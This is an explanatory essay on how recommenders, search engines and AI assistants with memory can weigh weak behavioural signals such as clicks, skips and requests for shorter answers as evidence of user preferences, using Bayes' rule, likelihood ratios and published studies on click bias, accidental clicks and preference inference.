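# Weighing weak behavioural signals as evidence for user preferences

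## Preferences, behavioural signals and how evidence is weighed

A preference learner is a system that uses a person's statements and behaviour to estimate what they want. Examples include search engines that order results for a particular user and recommenders, which pick the next video, song or product. AI assistants have become preference learners in the last few years, since many now keep a memory of each user and use it in later conversations. All of these systems record far more behaviour than statements. Users click, scroll past, replay, buy, ask for a rewrite or leave. Each such action, and sometimes a failure to act, is a behavioural signal, meaning that it may carry information about a preference. It usually carries little, because a user may click out of interest, in a hurry or by accident.

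Probability theory has a standard one-line calculation for how far a signal should move an estimate. Using it requires first stating exactly what the signal is supposed to be evidence for.

### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a person or group, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another. "This user likes short answers" is therefore shorthand for "this user prefers short answers to longer ones".

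A preference ranking depends on what the person wants the thing for. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, which depends on whether the person means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Similarly, the same user may want two lines from an assistant when checking a date and two pages when learning a subject, so a claim about preferred length is incomplete without a scope, the range of situations in which the preference holds. Some people will also have no ranking at all. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four, and a preference learner that assumes every user has a view on length will produce an estimate even for those who have none.

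In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Picking X over Y would then be the preference itself, leaving nothing to infer. Economists largely did not follow him, and the view that preferences are mental states now seems to prevail in both economics and psychology. On this view, people can choose something they do not prefer, for instance by mistake or because they never saw the alternative, so a choice is only evidence of a preference.

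### Lasting preferences and momentary wants

Systems have long used feedback both for short-term modelling of a user's immediate information need and for long-term profiling of persistent interests. Kelly and Teevan (2003) distinguish these uses in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, a bibliography of thirty early papers. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *PersonaMem-v3*, a personal-assistant benchmark derived from social-media histories. An interest in a hobby may persist, while one that comes with a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation may expire when the situation ends.

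A single request can express both a temporary want and a lasting preference. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in Singapore with strong air conditioning. They need the hotel for a week, but they may always want strong air conditioning, or want it only for Singapore in July. The assistant can't tell which from the request alone. Assistants tend to err by treating temporary wants as permanent, because a stored note stays in effect until something removes it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a similar error, in which a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, goes home, and finds that the assistant still places them in Singapore.

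The strength of a behavioural signal depends on which preference it is used to infer. A user who asks for a shorter version of an answer almost certainly wanted that answer shorter, but the request is much weaker evidence about how long they will want next week's answers to be.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an action the user takes to express an opinion, such as giving a rating or an instruction. Implicit feedback is behaviour with another purpose from which a system infers a preference, such as a click or the time spent reading. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) distinguish the two by the user's intention, but note that this does not settle every case. Some people give star ratings only as reminders to themselves. A "like" on a news article is explicit feedback on the article and implicit feedback on its topic. Jannach,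 Lerche and Zanker conclude that the two kinds form a continuum.

Requests to an assistant fall between explicit and implicit evidence of preferences. "Make this shorter" is an explicit instruction about the current text, but only implicit evidence about how long the user wants later responses to be. Treating it as explicit for later responses too would turn a request about one answer into a general rule.

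Research groups also differ on whether clicks count as implicit or explicit feedback. Work on search has long treated them as implicit, along with reading time and the rewording of queries, according to the literature review in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026). Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) class clicks as explicit, along with likes, comments and follows, in *GISTBench*, a test of how well language models can infer a user's interests from an engagement history. Comparisons of published shares of explicit feedback therefore need to account for how each study classifies clicks.

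### How implicit feedback came into use

Researchers turned to implicit feedback mainly because explicit ratings take effort from users. By 2003, search systems had asked for explicit judgements for more than thirty years: users marked documents as relevant, supplied keywords or answered questions about their interests. Nichols (1998), in *Implicit Rating and Filtering*, observed that the effort of rating a document may outweigh any benefit to the rater, so too few ratings are collected. Oard and Kim (2001), in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, added the mental effort of choosing a rating for each document, and thought it unwise to rely too heavily on explicit feedback. Observing what users already do takes no extra effort from them. According to Kelly and Teevan, the usual view was that the resulting data would be less accurate but that the quantity could make up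 for it.

The first experiments on whether behaviour indicates interest gave mixed results. In a 1994 study by Morita and Shinoda, summarised by Kelly and Teevan, eight people spent six weeks reading every article in their newsgroups and rating their interest in each, about 8,000 articles in all. They spent longer on the articles they found interesting. Saving an article, copying it or following it up had no relation to interest, which is surprising because these actions seem to take more commitment than reading. Morita and Shinoda's best rule was to classify an article as interesting if someone read it for more than 20 seconds. This rule identified 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it selected were interesting.

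In 2001, Claypool and colleagues used a purpose-built browser to record 75 students during 20 to 30 minutes of free browsing and ask them to rate each page before it closed. Across 1,823 rated pages, time on the page and total scrolling correlated strongly with the ratings. The number of mouse clicks did not help predict them.

Both teams had to collect explicit ratings to learn how informative the implicit signals were. Researchers still need some independent way of knowing who has a preference before they can say how often people with that preference perform an action. Kelly and Teevan concluded with the caution that people may not be reading a page the whole time it is displayed, and may read it without being interested.

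Apart from cost, another argument for using behavioural data is that many people rate a film for its quality rather than for how much they enjoyed it, as Jannach and colleagues point out. Enjoyment is probably closer to what a recommender needs, so in such cases a record of what people watch may be a better guide than their ratings, although it cannot distinguish a film someone loved from one they sat through.

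Most recorded interaction today is implicit; in the data behind PersonaMem-v3, only about one signal in twenty is explicit. Assistants have shifted from explicit to implicit signals, as search engines and recommenders did, but much faster. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such an instruction. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among the things Claude remembers, and Claude can save them unprompted as the user chats. Google's Gemini can, with permission, consult a user's email, photos, searches and viewing history. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The model may conclude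 from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It has several equivalent versions, and the simplest for present purposes works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 3 to 7. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives it, is then:

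odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the user has the preference, divided by its probability if the user does not.

For example, a user asks an assistant to shorten an answer. Before the request, the assistant's only evidence about this user's preference is that 30% of users prefer short answers in general. Users with that preference make such a request in 40% of sessions, and other users do so in 20%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2, so the request doubles the odds that the user has the preference, from 3:7 to 6:7. The probability rises from 0.30 to 6/13, or about 0.46.

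Counting people gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 users with one session each:

| | Ask for a shorter answer | Do not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally prefer short answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Do not | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 people who ask, 120 have the preference, which is again 46%. The request doubles the odds, but most people who make it do not generally prefer short answers, so an assistant that wrote "prefers concise replies" into its memory after one request would be wrong more often than right. Among the 740 who do not ask, 180 have the preference, so a session without the request lowers the probability from 0.30 to about 0.24.

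Only the ratio between the two rates affects the result. If the request occurred in 4% of sessions for users with the preference and 2% for the rest, it would be ten times rarer and exactly as informative. A striking signal can therefore be weak evidence. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a furious message in capital letters about the length of an answer turns up in 1% of sessions with users who generally prefer short answers and in 0.9% of sessions with everyone else, because most such outbursts come from people having a bad day. The ratio is about 1.1, so the probability only goes from 0.30 to 0.32, even though a designer reading the logs would remember the message for weeks. Another user might cut an answer down to its first paragraph, without comment, before pasting it into a document. If that happens in 8% of sessions with the preference and 1% without it, the ratio is 8 and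 the probability reaches 0.77.

If the ratio is 1, the signal is equally likely whether or not the user has the preference, so the odds don't change. Some writers prefer to measure evidence by the logarithm of the ratio, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, because multiplication then becomes addition. The logarithm is zero for a ratio of 1 and negative for a ratio below 1, which counts against the preference.

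The odds before the signal matter as much as the likelihood ratio, and people easily forget them. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a positive test result occurs 99% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 2% of the time if it is false, a ratio of about 50. The hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.005, so even after the positive result the odds are only 1 to 4. A preference that one user in two hundred holds would need stronger evidence than this to be more likely than not. The starting odds also matter for Morita and Shinoda's 20-second rule. Its 70% is a probability after the signal, so the strength of the evidence from reading time depends on how many articles were interesting to begin with. The likelihood ratio was about 2.3 if half of them were, and above 9 if one in five was.

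Keeping the two factors apart is useful because people who disagree about the starting odds may still agree about the ratio. One designer might think that 10% of users prefer short answers and another that 50% do. If both apply a ratio of 2 to the same request, the first should put the probability that this user prefers short answers at 0.18 and the second at 0.67. They disagree about users in general, so they could settle the matter with a survey, but not by arguing further about what this request meant.

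The ratio in the short-answer example is low because 140 users ask for a shorter answer without generally preferring one. Some are in a hurry, some are reading on a phone, and some already knew half of the answer. Each of these is a rival cause, an explanation of the signal other than the preference in question. The more often rival causes produce the request, the closer its ratio comes to 1.

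## Why one action is weak evidence: its possible causes

Some rival causes weaken a signal far more than others. Suppose one in ten users of a video site likes beekeeping, and the site is estimating whether a particular user does. Its log contains a single view of a beekeeping video by that user. How much that view should change the estimate depends on what led to it. The table gives invented figures for five situations.

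| Situation | Chance of a view if the user likes beekeeping | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain title: "Inspecting a hive in spring" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Sensational title: "Man wears 40,000 bees" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Vague title: "What I found this morning" | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| User wants a present for a beekeeper | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
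| Video starts automatically | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

With the plain title, interest in beekeeping is almost the only reason to click, so a view is fairly strong evidence of that interest. The sensational title attracts more than four times as many viewers, but most of them are curious about the man, not bees, and their curiosity ends with the video. A view under this title is therefore poor evidence of an interest in beekeeping, though it may be evidence of some other preference, such as a taste for stunts.

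A vague title draws clicks from people who want to find out what the item is. If it turns out to be a video about beekeeping, the click doesn't show that they wanted one, because they didn't know the subject when they clicked. Whether they keep watching for the next minute is better evidence.

People also act for someone else. A user looking for a beekeeper's birthday present may watch a whole beekeeping video and then spend an hour comparing gloves, with no interest in keeping bees. This behaviour is deliberate and can take effort, so a preference learner that only screens out careless clicks won't filter it out.

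A default is an outcome that happens unless the user steps in. If the site plays the video automatically after another one, the view is certain whether or not the user wants to watch it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Only stopping the video would be an action. Similarly, if an assistant gives long answers by default, a user who has left the setting alone for a year may like long answers or may never have opened the menu.

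### Hurry and explaining away

In the earlier example, one request for a shorter answer raised the probability that a user generally prefers short answers from 0.30 to 0.46. Suppose the assistant can also see from the user's calendar that a meeting starts in four minutes. People rushing to a meeting usually want a short answer whatever they generally prefer, so assume the probability of the request is now 0.9 if the user has the preference and 0.8 if not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and the request raises the probability of the preference from 0.30 to only about 0.33.

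This is called explaining away, where support for one cause of an observed effect falls when we learn of another sufficient cause. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate it with a homeowner who finds the lawn wet in the morning and concludes that the new sprinklers worked. The homeowner then reads in the newspaper that it rained overnight and becomes less sure about the sprinklers. Both may have wet the grass, but the rain alone would explain it.

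The original figures for the request already included users in a hurry. If users are in a hurry in a fifth of sessions, whether or not they prefer short answers, the 260 requests from the earlier count of 1,000 users divide as follows.

| | Requests | From users who generally prefer short answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 166 | 54 | 33% |
| Not rushing | 94 | 66 | 70% |
| All requests | 260 | 120 | 46% |

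Ruling out hurry is therefore even more useful than confirming it. If the user has a free afternoon, the same request has a likelihood ratio of 5.5 and raises the probability to 0.70. An assistant that knows nothing about the user's day can only use the average of the two cases.

The psychologist Harold Kelley turned this reasoning into a rule for judging other people, called the discounting principle. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) states that an observer should not attribute an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is present. Many writers use "discounting" and "explaining away" interchangeably, but Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish them. In their usage, explaining away returns a cause's probability to its starting level, while discounting lowers it below that level. In the example, the probability ends slightly above its starting value of 0.30 because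 not every user in a hurry asks for a shorter answer. If they all did, the request would leave the probability at exactly 0.30.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer also list four things that determine how much discounting is justified: how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, how many causes there are, and whether the causes are independent. Independence is easy to overlook. A hospital doctor may prefer short answers because they are in a hurry most of the day. If people who like short answers are rushing twice as often as other people, learning about the meeting by itself doubles the odds of the preference, so hurry is evidence for the preference as well as a rival cause.

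People follow the principle only partly. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977) reports an experiment in which participants did not change their estimate of how likely one cause was when they heard that a second was possible. They lowered it only when they heard that the second cause had definitely played a part. Keeping the same estimate after hearing of a possible second cause is reasonable for someone who had allowed for that cause from the start, as the 46% figure does for hurry, but a mistake for someone who had not thought of it.

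People often infer that an action reflects someone's opinion even when they know that something else fully explains it. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1967 study by Jones and Harris in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some heard that the writer had chosen the side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. The second group still inferred that the writer held the opinion in the essay, although less strongly than the first group did. Gilbert and Malone report scores of experiments with similar results. A designer reading user logs is in a similar position to those students, but usually isn't told when something other than the user's preference caused an action.

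Language models make this mistake less often. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models a set of judgement tasks that 48 New York University students had done earlier. Each task described two independent causes of one effect. They measured explaining away as the drop in the probability a participant gave to one cause when the other was present rather than absent, with the effect present both times. The drop was about 0.1 for people and much larger for most of the models. Irrelevant text in the prompt reduced it in many models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared four older models and found no explaining away in GPT-3.5 or Gemini-Pro.

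However, the prompts in these tasks included both causes, whereas a log of user behaviour rarely records why someone acted. Dettki and colleagues also found that most models accounted less than people did for causes missing from the prompt. This weakness may matter more for inferring preferences than the models' skill with stated causes, because the assistant isn't told about the meeting or the beekeeping friend.

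### Position on the page

People click more on items near the top of a page, partly because those items are often better and partly because they are at the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tried to separate these two causes. They had 34 Cornell students answer ten questions with Google, and recorded the eye movements of 29 of them along with the clicks. Separate judges then ranked the results on each page by how promising their abstracts (the title, snippet and address that Google shows) looked. When two judges each preferred one of a pair of abstracts, they preferred the same one in 89.5% of cases.

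The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google may have put the better result first, so the researchers ran a second phase with 22 new students in three groups. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole list in reverse. None of the students suspected that any results had been reordered.

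Students favoured the first search result even when judges thought the second had the better abstract. On the normal and swapped pages combined, when the judges rated the top two abstracts as equal, students clicked the first result alone 20 times and the second alone 4 times. When the judges preferred the second abstract, the counts were 15 and 9. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in the search engine.

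The students considered more than the order of the results. On reversed pages, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked on results that the judges thought worse, so a click depends partly on the quality of the other results on the page.

The published counts give a rough estimate of how strongly a click on either of the top two results indicates that it is the better one. Students clicked the first result on 56% of pages where it was the better of the two and on 34% of pages where it was the worse, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. They clicked the second result on 23% of pages where it was better and 6% where it was worse, a ratio of about 3.7. The counts are small (the 6% rests on four clicks), but they fit the general argument, because trust in the search engine is another possible cause of a click on the first result and makes a click on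 the second less likely.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is hard to read as a sign that a result is good, but easier to read as a comparison between results. If a student clicked the third result and passed over the second, the third probably looked more relevant. They called this reading "Click > Skip Above" and tested it and several other readings against the judges' assessments. The table shows how often four of these readings agreed with the judges, in per cent.

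| Reading | First phase | Second phase, normal | Swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked over skipped above | 80.8 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 83.0 |
| Last click over skipped above | 83.1 | 89.7 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Clicked over the next result, if not clicked | 84.1 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 28.6 |

Guessing would score 50%, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, which is a practical upper limit for the first phase. The "clicked over skipped above" rule, which treats a clicked result as preferred to the unclicked results above it, comes fairly close to that limit, and changing the order of the results made no statistically significant difference to its accuracy. The rule holds up because it counts only clicks that go against the order of the page.

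The third reading had the best score in the first phase, but much of that score came from Google's ranking. Someone who clicked the first result every time without looking would have scored 62.4%, because Google had usually put the better result first. A reading of behaviour can therefore appear accurate merely because it reproduces the system's existing ranking. The fourth reading, which assumes that people move on to better results, scored below chance on the altered pages, though there were few observations.

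### Skips and silence

A common way to handle position is the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

probability of a click = probability that the user sees the item × probability that it appeals when seen

Suppose, again with invented figures, that users see the top item on a page 90% of the time and the sixth item 30% of the time. When they see a beekeeping video, half of the people who like beekeeping click it, as do a tenth of everyone else. In the top position, the chance of a click is 0.45 for people who like beekeeping and 0.09 for everyone else. In the sixth position, the chances are 0.15 and 0.03. The likelihood ratio is 5 in both positions, because a user who clicked must have seen the item, so the chance of seeing it cancels out.

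When a user doesn't click, the chance that they saw the item does not cancel out of the likelihood ratio. For an item at the top, the probability of no click is 0.55 if the user likes beekeeping and 0.91 if they don't, a ratio of 0.60. In sixth place, where most people who don't click never decided against the item, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.97, a ratio of 0.88. If 30% of users like beekeeping, a skip at the top lowers the probability that this user does to 0.21, while a skip in sixth place lowers it only to 0.27.

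In the eye-tracking data, before students clicked the first result, they had looked at the second on 57% of occasions, the third on 30% and the fifth on 9%. They were more likely to have looked at results above the one they clicked. Before clicking the third, for example, they had looked at the second 83% of the time. This is why "clicked over skipped above" uses only the results above the click. The student had probably not seen an unclicked result further down.

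The examination model is too simple because it assumes that position affects only whether a user sees an item. Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at the top two results about equally often but still clicked the first more often. Position must therefore also affect how appealing an item is once it has been seen. A preference learner that corrects only for visibility will still overrate clicks on the top results.

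A user's silence can also have several causes. Suppose a user receives a long answer and says nothing about its length. The user may have liked it, read only the last line, or given up. Some users don't know that they can ask for a shorter version, so that request is outside their choice set (the options they knew about and could have taken). These users wouldn't ask whether or not they liked the length, so the missing request has a likelihood ratio of 1.

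A user's next action can help explain why they clicked nothing. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims and colleagues, 2007) extended the group's earlier analysis to series of searches on one question. About 40% of queries in the second phase drew no click. Often the student then reworded the query and clicked a result in the new list. The assumption that this result was better than the top two in the ignored list matched the judges' assessments 84% of the time, and at least 80% of the time under each ordering. A second attempt after an ignored page is therefore good evidence that the first page failed, whereas a student who clicked nothing and stopped searching might have found the answer in a snippet.

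### Accidental clicks

Accidental clicks don't depend on what the user wants, so they add about the same amount to the probability of a click for interested and uninterested users. They lower the ratio of those probabilities most when deliberate clicks are rare. If 2% of interested users and 0.2% of uninterested users click an advertisement on purpose, the ratio is 10. If another 0.5% of each group click it by mistake, the figures become 2.5% and 0.7%, and the ratio drops to about 3.6.

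Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, looked for accidental ad clicks in Yahoo's mobile apps. They measured dwell time, which is how long a user stays on the advertiser's page before returning to the app. They expected three kinds of click. In an accidental click, the user returns to the app immediately. In a short click, the user meant to click but was uncertain about the item, and found the page disappointing. In a long click, the user stays on the page.

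For each advertisement, they fitted statistical models that split the dwell times into one, two or three overlapping groups, and kept the model that best balanced fit against complexity. They tested two samples, each with about 10,000 advertisements and 6.5 million clicks, and kept the three-group model for 82.5% of advertisements in one and 65.4% in the other. The quickest group centred on about two seconds. They used its median as the cut-off for an accidental click, about 2.4 seconds for Android apps and 1.8 seconds for iPhone apps.

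Nobody asked the users whether they had clicked by mistake, so "accidental" is an interpretation of a cluster of very short visits. One reason to accept it is that when those clicks were removed from the training data of Yahoo's click-prediction model, the click rate on the advertisements it selected rose by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. The cut-off is also cautious, because it is the median of the quickest group, so about half of that group still counts as intentional.

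Tolomei and colleagues kept the share of accidental clicks confidential but published the discounts that advertisers would receive for them. These discounts, which depend on how each app compares with the best one, imply that at least 28% of the clicks on one app and 36% on another fell below the cut-off. A learner that treated every click on those apps as a sign of interest would often have been wrong.

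*Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) points out that dwell time is available only after the click. This is a drawback for a system choosing which advertisement to show, but a preference learner can wait a few seconds before recording anything. The paper traces most unintentional clicks to poor or even malicious page design on mobile devices that puts advertisements next to things people mean to tap. A change of layout can therefore change what a click means even if the users stay the same.

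### What else was available

Small children take the available options into account when they work out what someone likes. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. That kind made up all of the toys in the box for one group of children, half for another and 18% for a third. Each child then had to pick the toy that the puppet liked from a toy of that kind, a toy of the box's other kind and an unfamiliar toy.

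*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that, over two trials with different toys, children chose the toy of a puppet named Squirrel an average of 0.96 times when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half of the box, and 1.67 times when it was rare. Random choice would give 0.67. The puppet did the same thing in all three conditions. In a related experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, toddlers watched an adult play happily with five toys of one kind. They inferred a preference only if that kind was scarce in the box.

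The children's answers follow the likelihood ratio between a puppet that always takes red discs when it can and one that takes toys at random. A single red disc from the 18% box has a ratio of 1/0.18, or about 5.6. The ratio is 2 for the half-and-half box and 1 for the box of red discs. Similarly, a user who picks the only documentary on a page of comedies gives better evidence of liking documentaries than one who picks from a page of documentaries.

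Lucas and colleagues built a Bayesian model of the children's reasoning, using a rule from economics in which the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value to the chooser. The model matched the children's answers well except in the condition with only red discs, where they chose Squirrel's toy somewhat more often than predicted. The gap was small enough to be chance, but the fit improved when the researchers gave Squirrel the extra option, at each step, of leaving the toys alone. Similarly, when a log shows that a user watched one of ten similar videos, the user may have had no preference among them. But the user could have closed the app, so the choice may still be evidence that they like that kind of video.

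### What the person believed

A person can choose only from the options they know about. They can also be wrong about those options, or make plans they later fail to follow. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, proposed inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together from the same actions.

Their examples take place on a small street map with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store. Both choices make sense if Alice and Beth each prefer the cafe on reflection but find donuts tempting at close range, and only Beth foresaw the temptation.

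The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days. A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes, much as Alice does at the door of the donut store.

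Evans and colleagues define a possible person by five things: what they value, what they believe about the shops, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience, and how randomly they act. For each combination, the model calculates how probable the observed route would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of that combination. Alice's route could mean that she acts very randomly. Otherwise, she probably values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may also have been heading there, found it shut and settled for the cafe. In that case, her arrival at the cafe is weak evidence that she likes it.

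This approach can reverse the conclusion that a simple count would give. In one set of three trips, a person gets donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, taking the long way round. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as random. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this may not be a real majority, but it is far more than one would expect if people just counted visits.

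The main support for the method is the comparison with human judges. But Alice and Beth are invented, so the experiments show that the model's inferences roughly match people's, not that either are right about anyone's preferences. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work. Allowing for more beliefs and biases also leaves more possible explanations for each action, and behaviour alone is not always enough to tell a preference from a bias.

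Inexperience also leads people to choose things they do not prefer. A newcomer to an assistant may accept long answers for weeks before discovering how to get better ones, and a system that assumed the newcomer was competent from the first day would misread those choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer what someone wants while that person is still learning to act well. It considers two kinds of improvement. In one, the person's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero; in the other, their choices settle into a stable pattern that favours better options but keeps some randomness. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

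## How strongly an action indicates a preference

Some actions have few likely causes other than a preference. A user might ask for one shorter answer because they are in a hurry, but that rarely explains why they type "keep answers short from now on". Suppose this instruction appears in 10% of sessions with users who generally prefer short answers and in 0.2% of sessions with everyone else. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below unless they come from a named study.) The likelihood ratio is 50, so the instruction raises the probability that the user generally prefers short answers from 0.30 to about 0.96.

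The instruction is strong evidence of the preference, but nine in ten users with the preference don't type it in a given session. Its absence is therefore very weak evidence against the preference. One session without it lowers the probability that the user has the preference only from 0.30 to 0.28.

### Why an action has no fixed strength

Now suppose the developers put a button under every answer that reads "Shorter from now on". Tapping is easier than typing, so 30% of sessions with users who prefer short answers include a tap. Other users tap the button in 6% of sessions, because they want to shorten the answer in front of them and don't think about later ones. The ratio is now 5, a tenth of what it was when users typed the same instruction, and a tap raises the probability to 0.68.

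A designer can avoid estimating ratios by giving each type of action a fixed number of points, as the PersonaMem-v3 benchmark does. Such a scale may be right on average but wrong for a particular user or page. *A novel confidence estimation method for heterogeneous implicit feedback* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in online shops. Adding an item to the cart usually suggests more interest than clicking on it, but shoppers also add competing products to the cart and then buy only one. Some people keep possible purchases in their favourites, others keep them in the cart, and some click often but rarely buy.

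Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a user's other actions, how likely the user was to buy an item. They used that probability, instead of fixed points, as the weight of the evidence. On data from the Chinese shopping site Tmall, this produced better recommendations than earlier methods. The method treats every purchase as certain evidence of a preference, which is risky when people buy presents.

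Another approach is to compare an action with what usually happens. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, Microsoft, 2006) measured how far the clicks on a search result differed from the number expected at its position on the page, and did the same for time spent on a page. Adding these and other behavioural measures improved the accuracy of search rankings by as much as 31% in a test with 3,000 queries. The comparison with a baseline was only one part of the method, so the whole gain can't be attributed to it.

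### A model of how people choose

To calculate a likelihood ratio, a preference learner has to know how probable an action is under each possible preference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one rule for many kinds of human behaviour towards robots. The probability that a person takes an option rises exponentially with its value to them, relative to the other options in the choice set:

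probability of an option = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick that option.

For example, suppose an assistant shows a user a short and a long version of an answer, and the user picks the short one. Assume the short version is worth 1 unit more than the long one to people who prefer short answers, and 1 unit less to people who prefer long answers. The table shows how often each kind of user would pick the short version.

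| | Prefers short | Indifferent | Prefers long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable chooser (β = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Reliable chooser (β = 3) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If 30% of users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, an unreliable chooser's pick of a short answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the probability that the user prefers short answers to 0.41. A reliable chooser's pick has a ratio of 20 and raises it to 0.90. A user who compares both versions carefully therefore gives much better evidence than one who taps whichever is nearer.

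Distinguishing a preference from indifference is harder. An indifferent user picks the short version half the time. Even if a user who prefers it always picks it, that user is only twice as likely to pick it as an indifferent one, so the likelihood ratio for a single choice can't exceed 2.

The formula multiplies value by β, so a careless user with a strong preference may choose exactly as a careful user with a weak one does, and their choices alone can't tell us which is which. With β = 0.5 and a difference in value of 6, the user picks the short version 95% of the time, the same as with β = 3 and a difference of 1.

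Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to actions that don't look like choices. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person would rather have it stand still than finish what it was doing. The person also could have pushed the robot's arm aside or given it an instruction, which suggests that stopping it was the better remedy. Similarly, a user who types a standing instruction could have asked for one rewrite instead.

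The main difficulty is that the learner usually has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. They also note that a robot with a mistaken model of the person may end up with worse goals than a designer could have written by hand.

### Why cost adds strength

An action is stronger evidence of a preference when it takes effort or money, or means giving up alternatives, because these put off people with weak motives more than people with strong ones.

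The exponential rule can show by how much. Suppose one in ten users of a site is keen on beekeeping and the rest are just curious. Learning about bees is worth 4 units to a keen user and 1 to a curious one, doing nothing is worth 0, and β is 1. An activity's net value is its worth to the user minus its cost.

| Activity | Cost | Chance if keen | Chance if curious | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being keen afterwards |
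|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free video | 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Evening talk | 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 0.41 |
| Weekend course | 6 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 18 | 0.66 |

An action is stronger evidence of a preference when the person gives up more to do it. Watching a free video on a subject is weak evidence that a user is keen on it, because most users who are merely curious watch it too. Few people take a weekend course on the subject, even among keen users, but most who take one are keen, so taking it is stronger evidence. A retired user with free weekends gives up less to take the course than a parent of small children does, so taking it is weaker evidence about the retired user.

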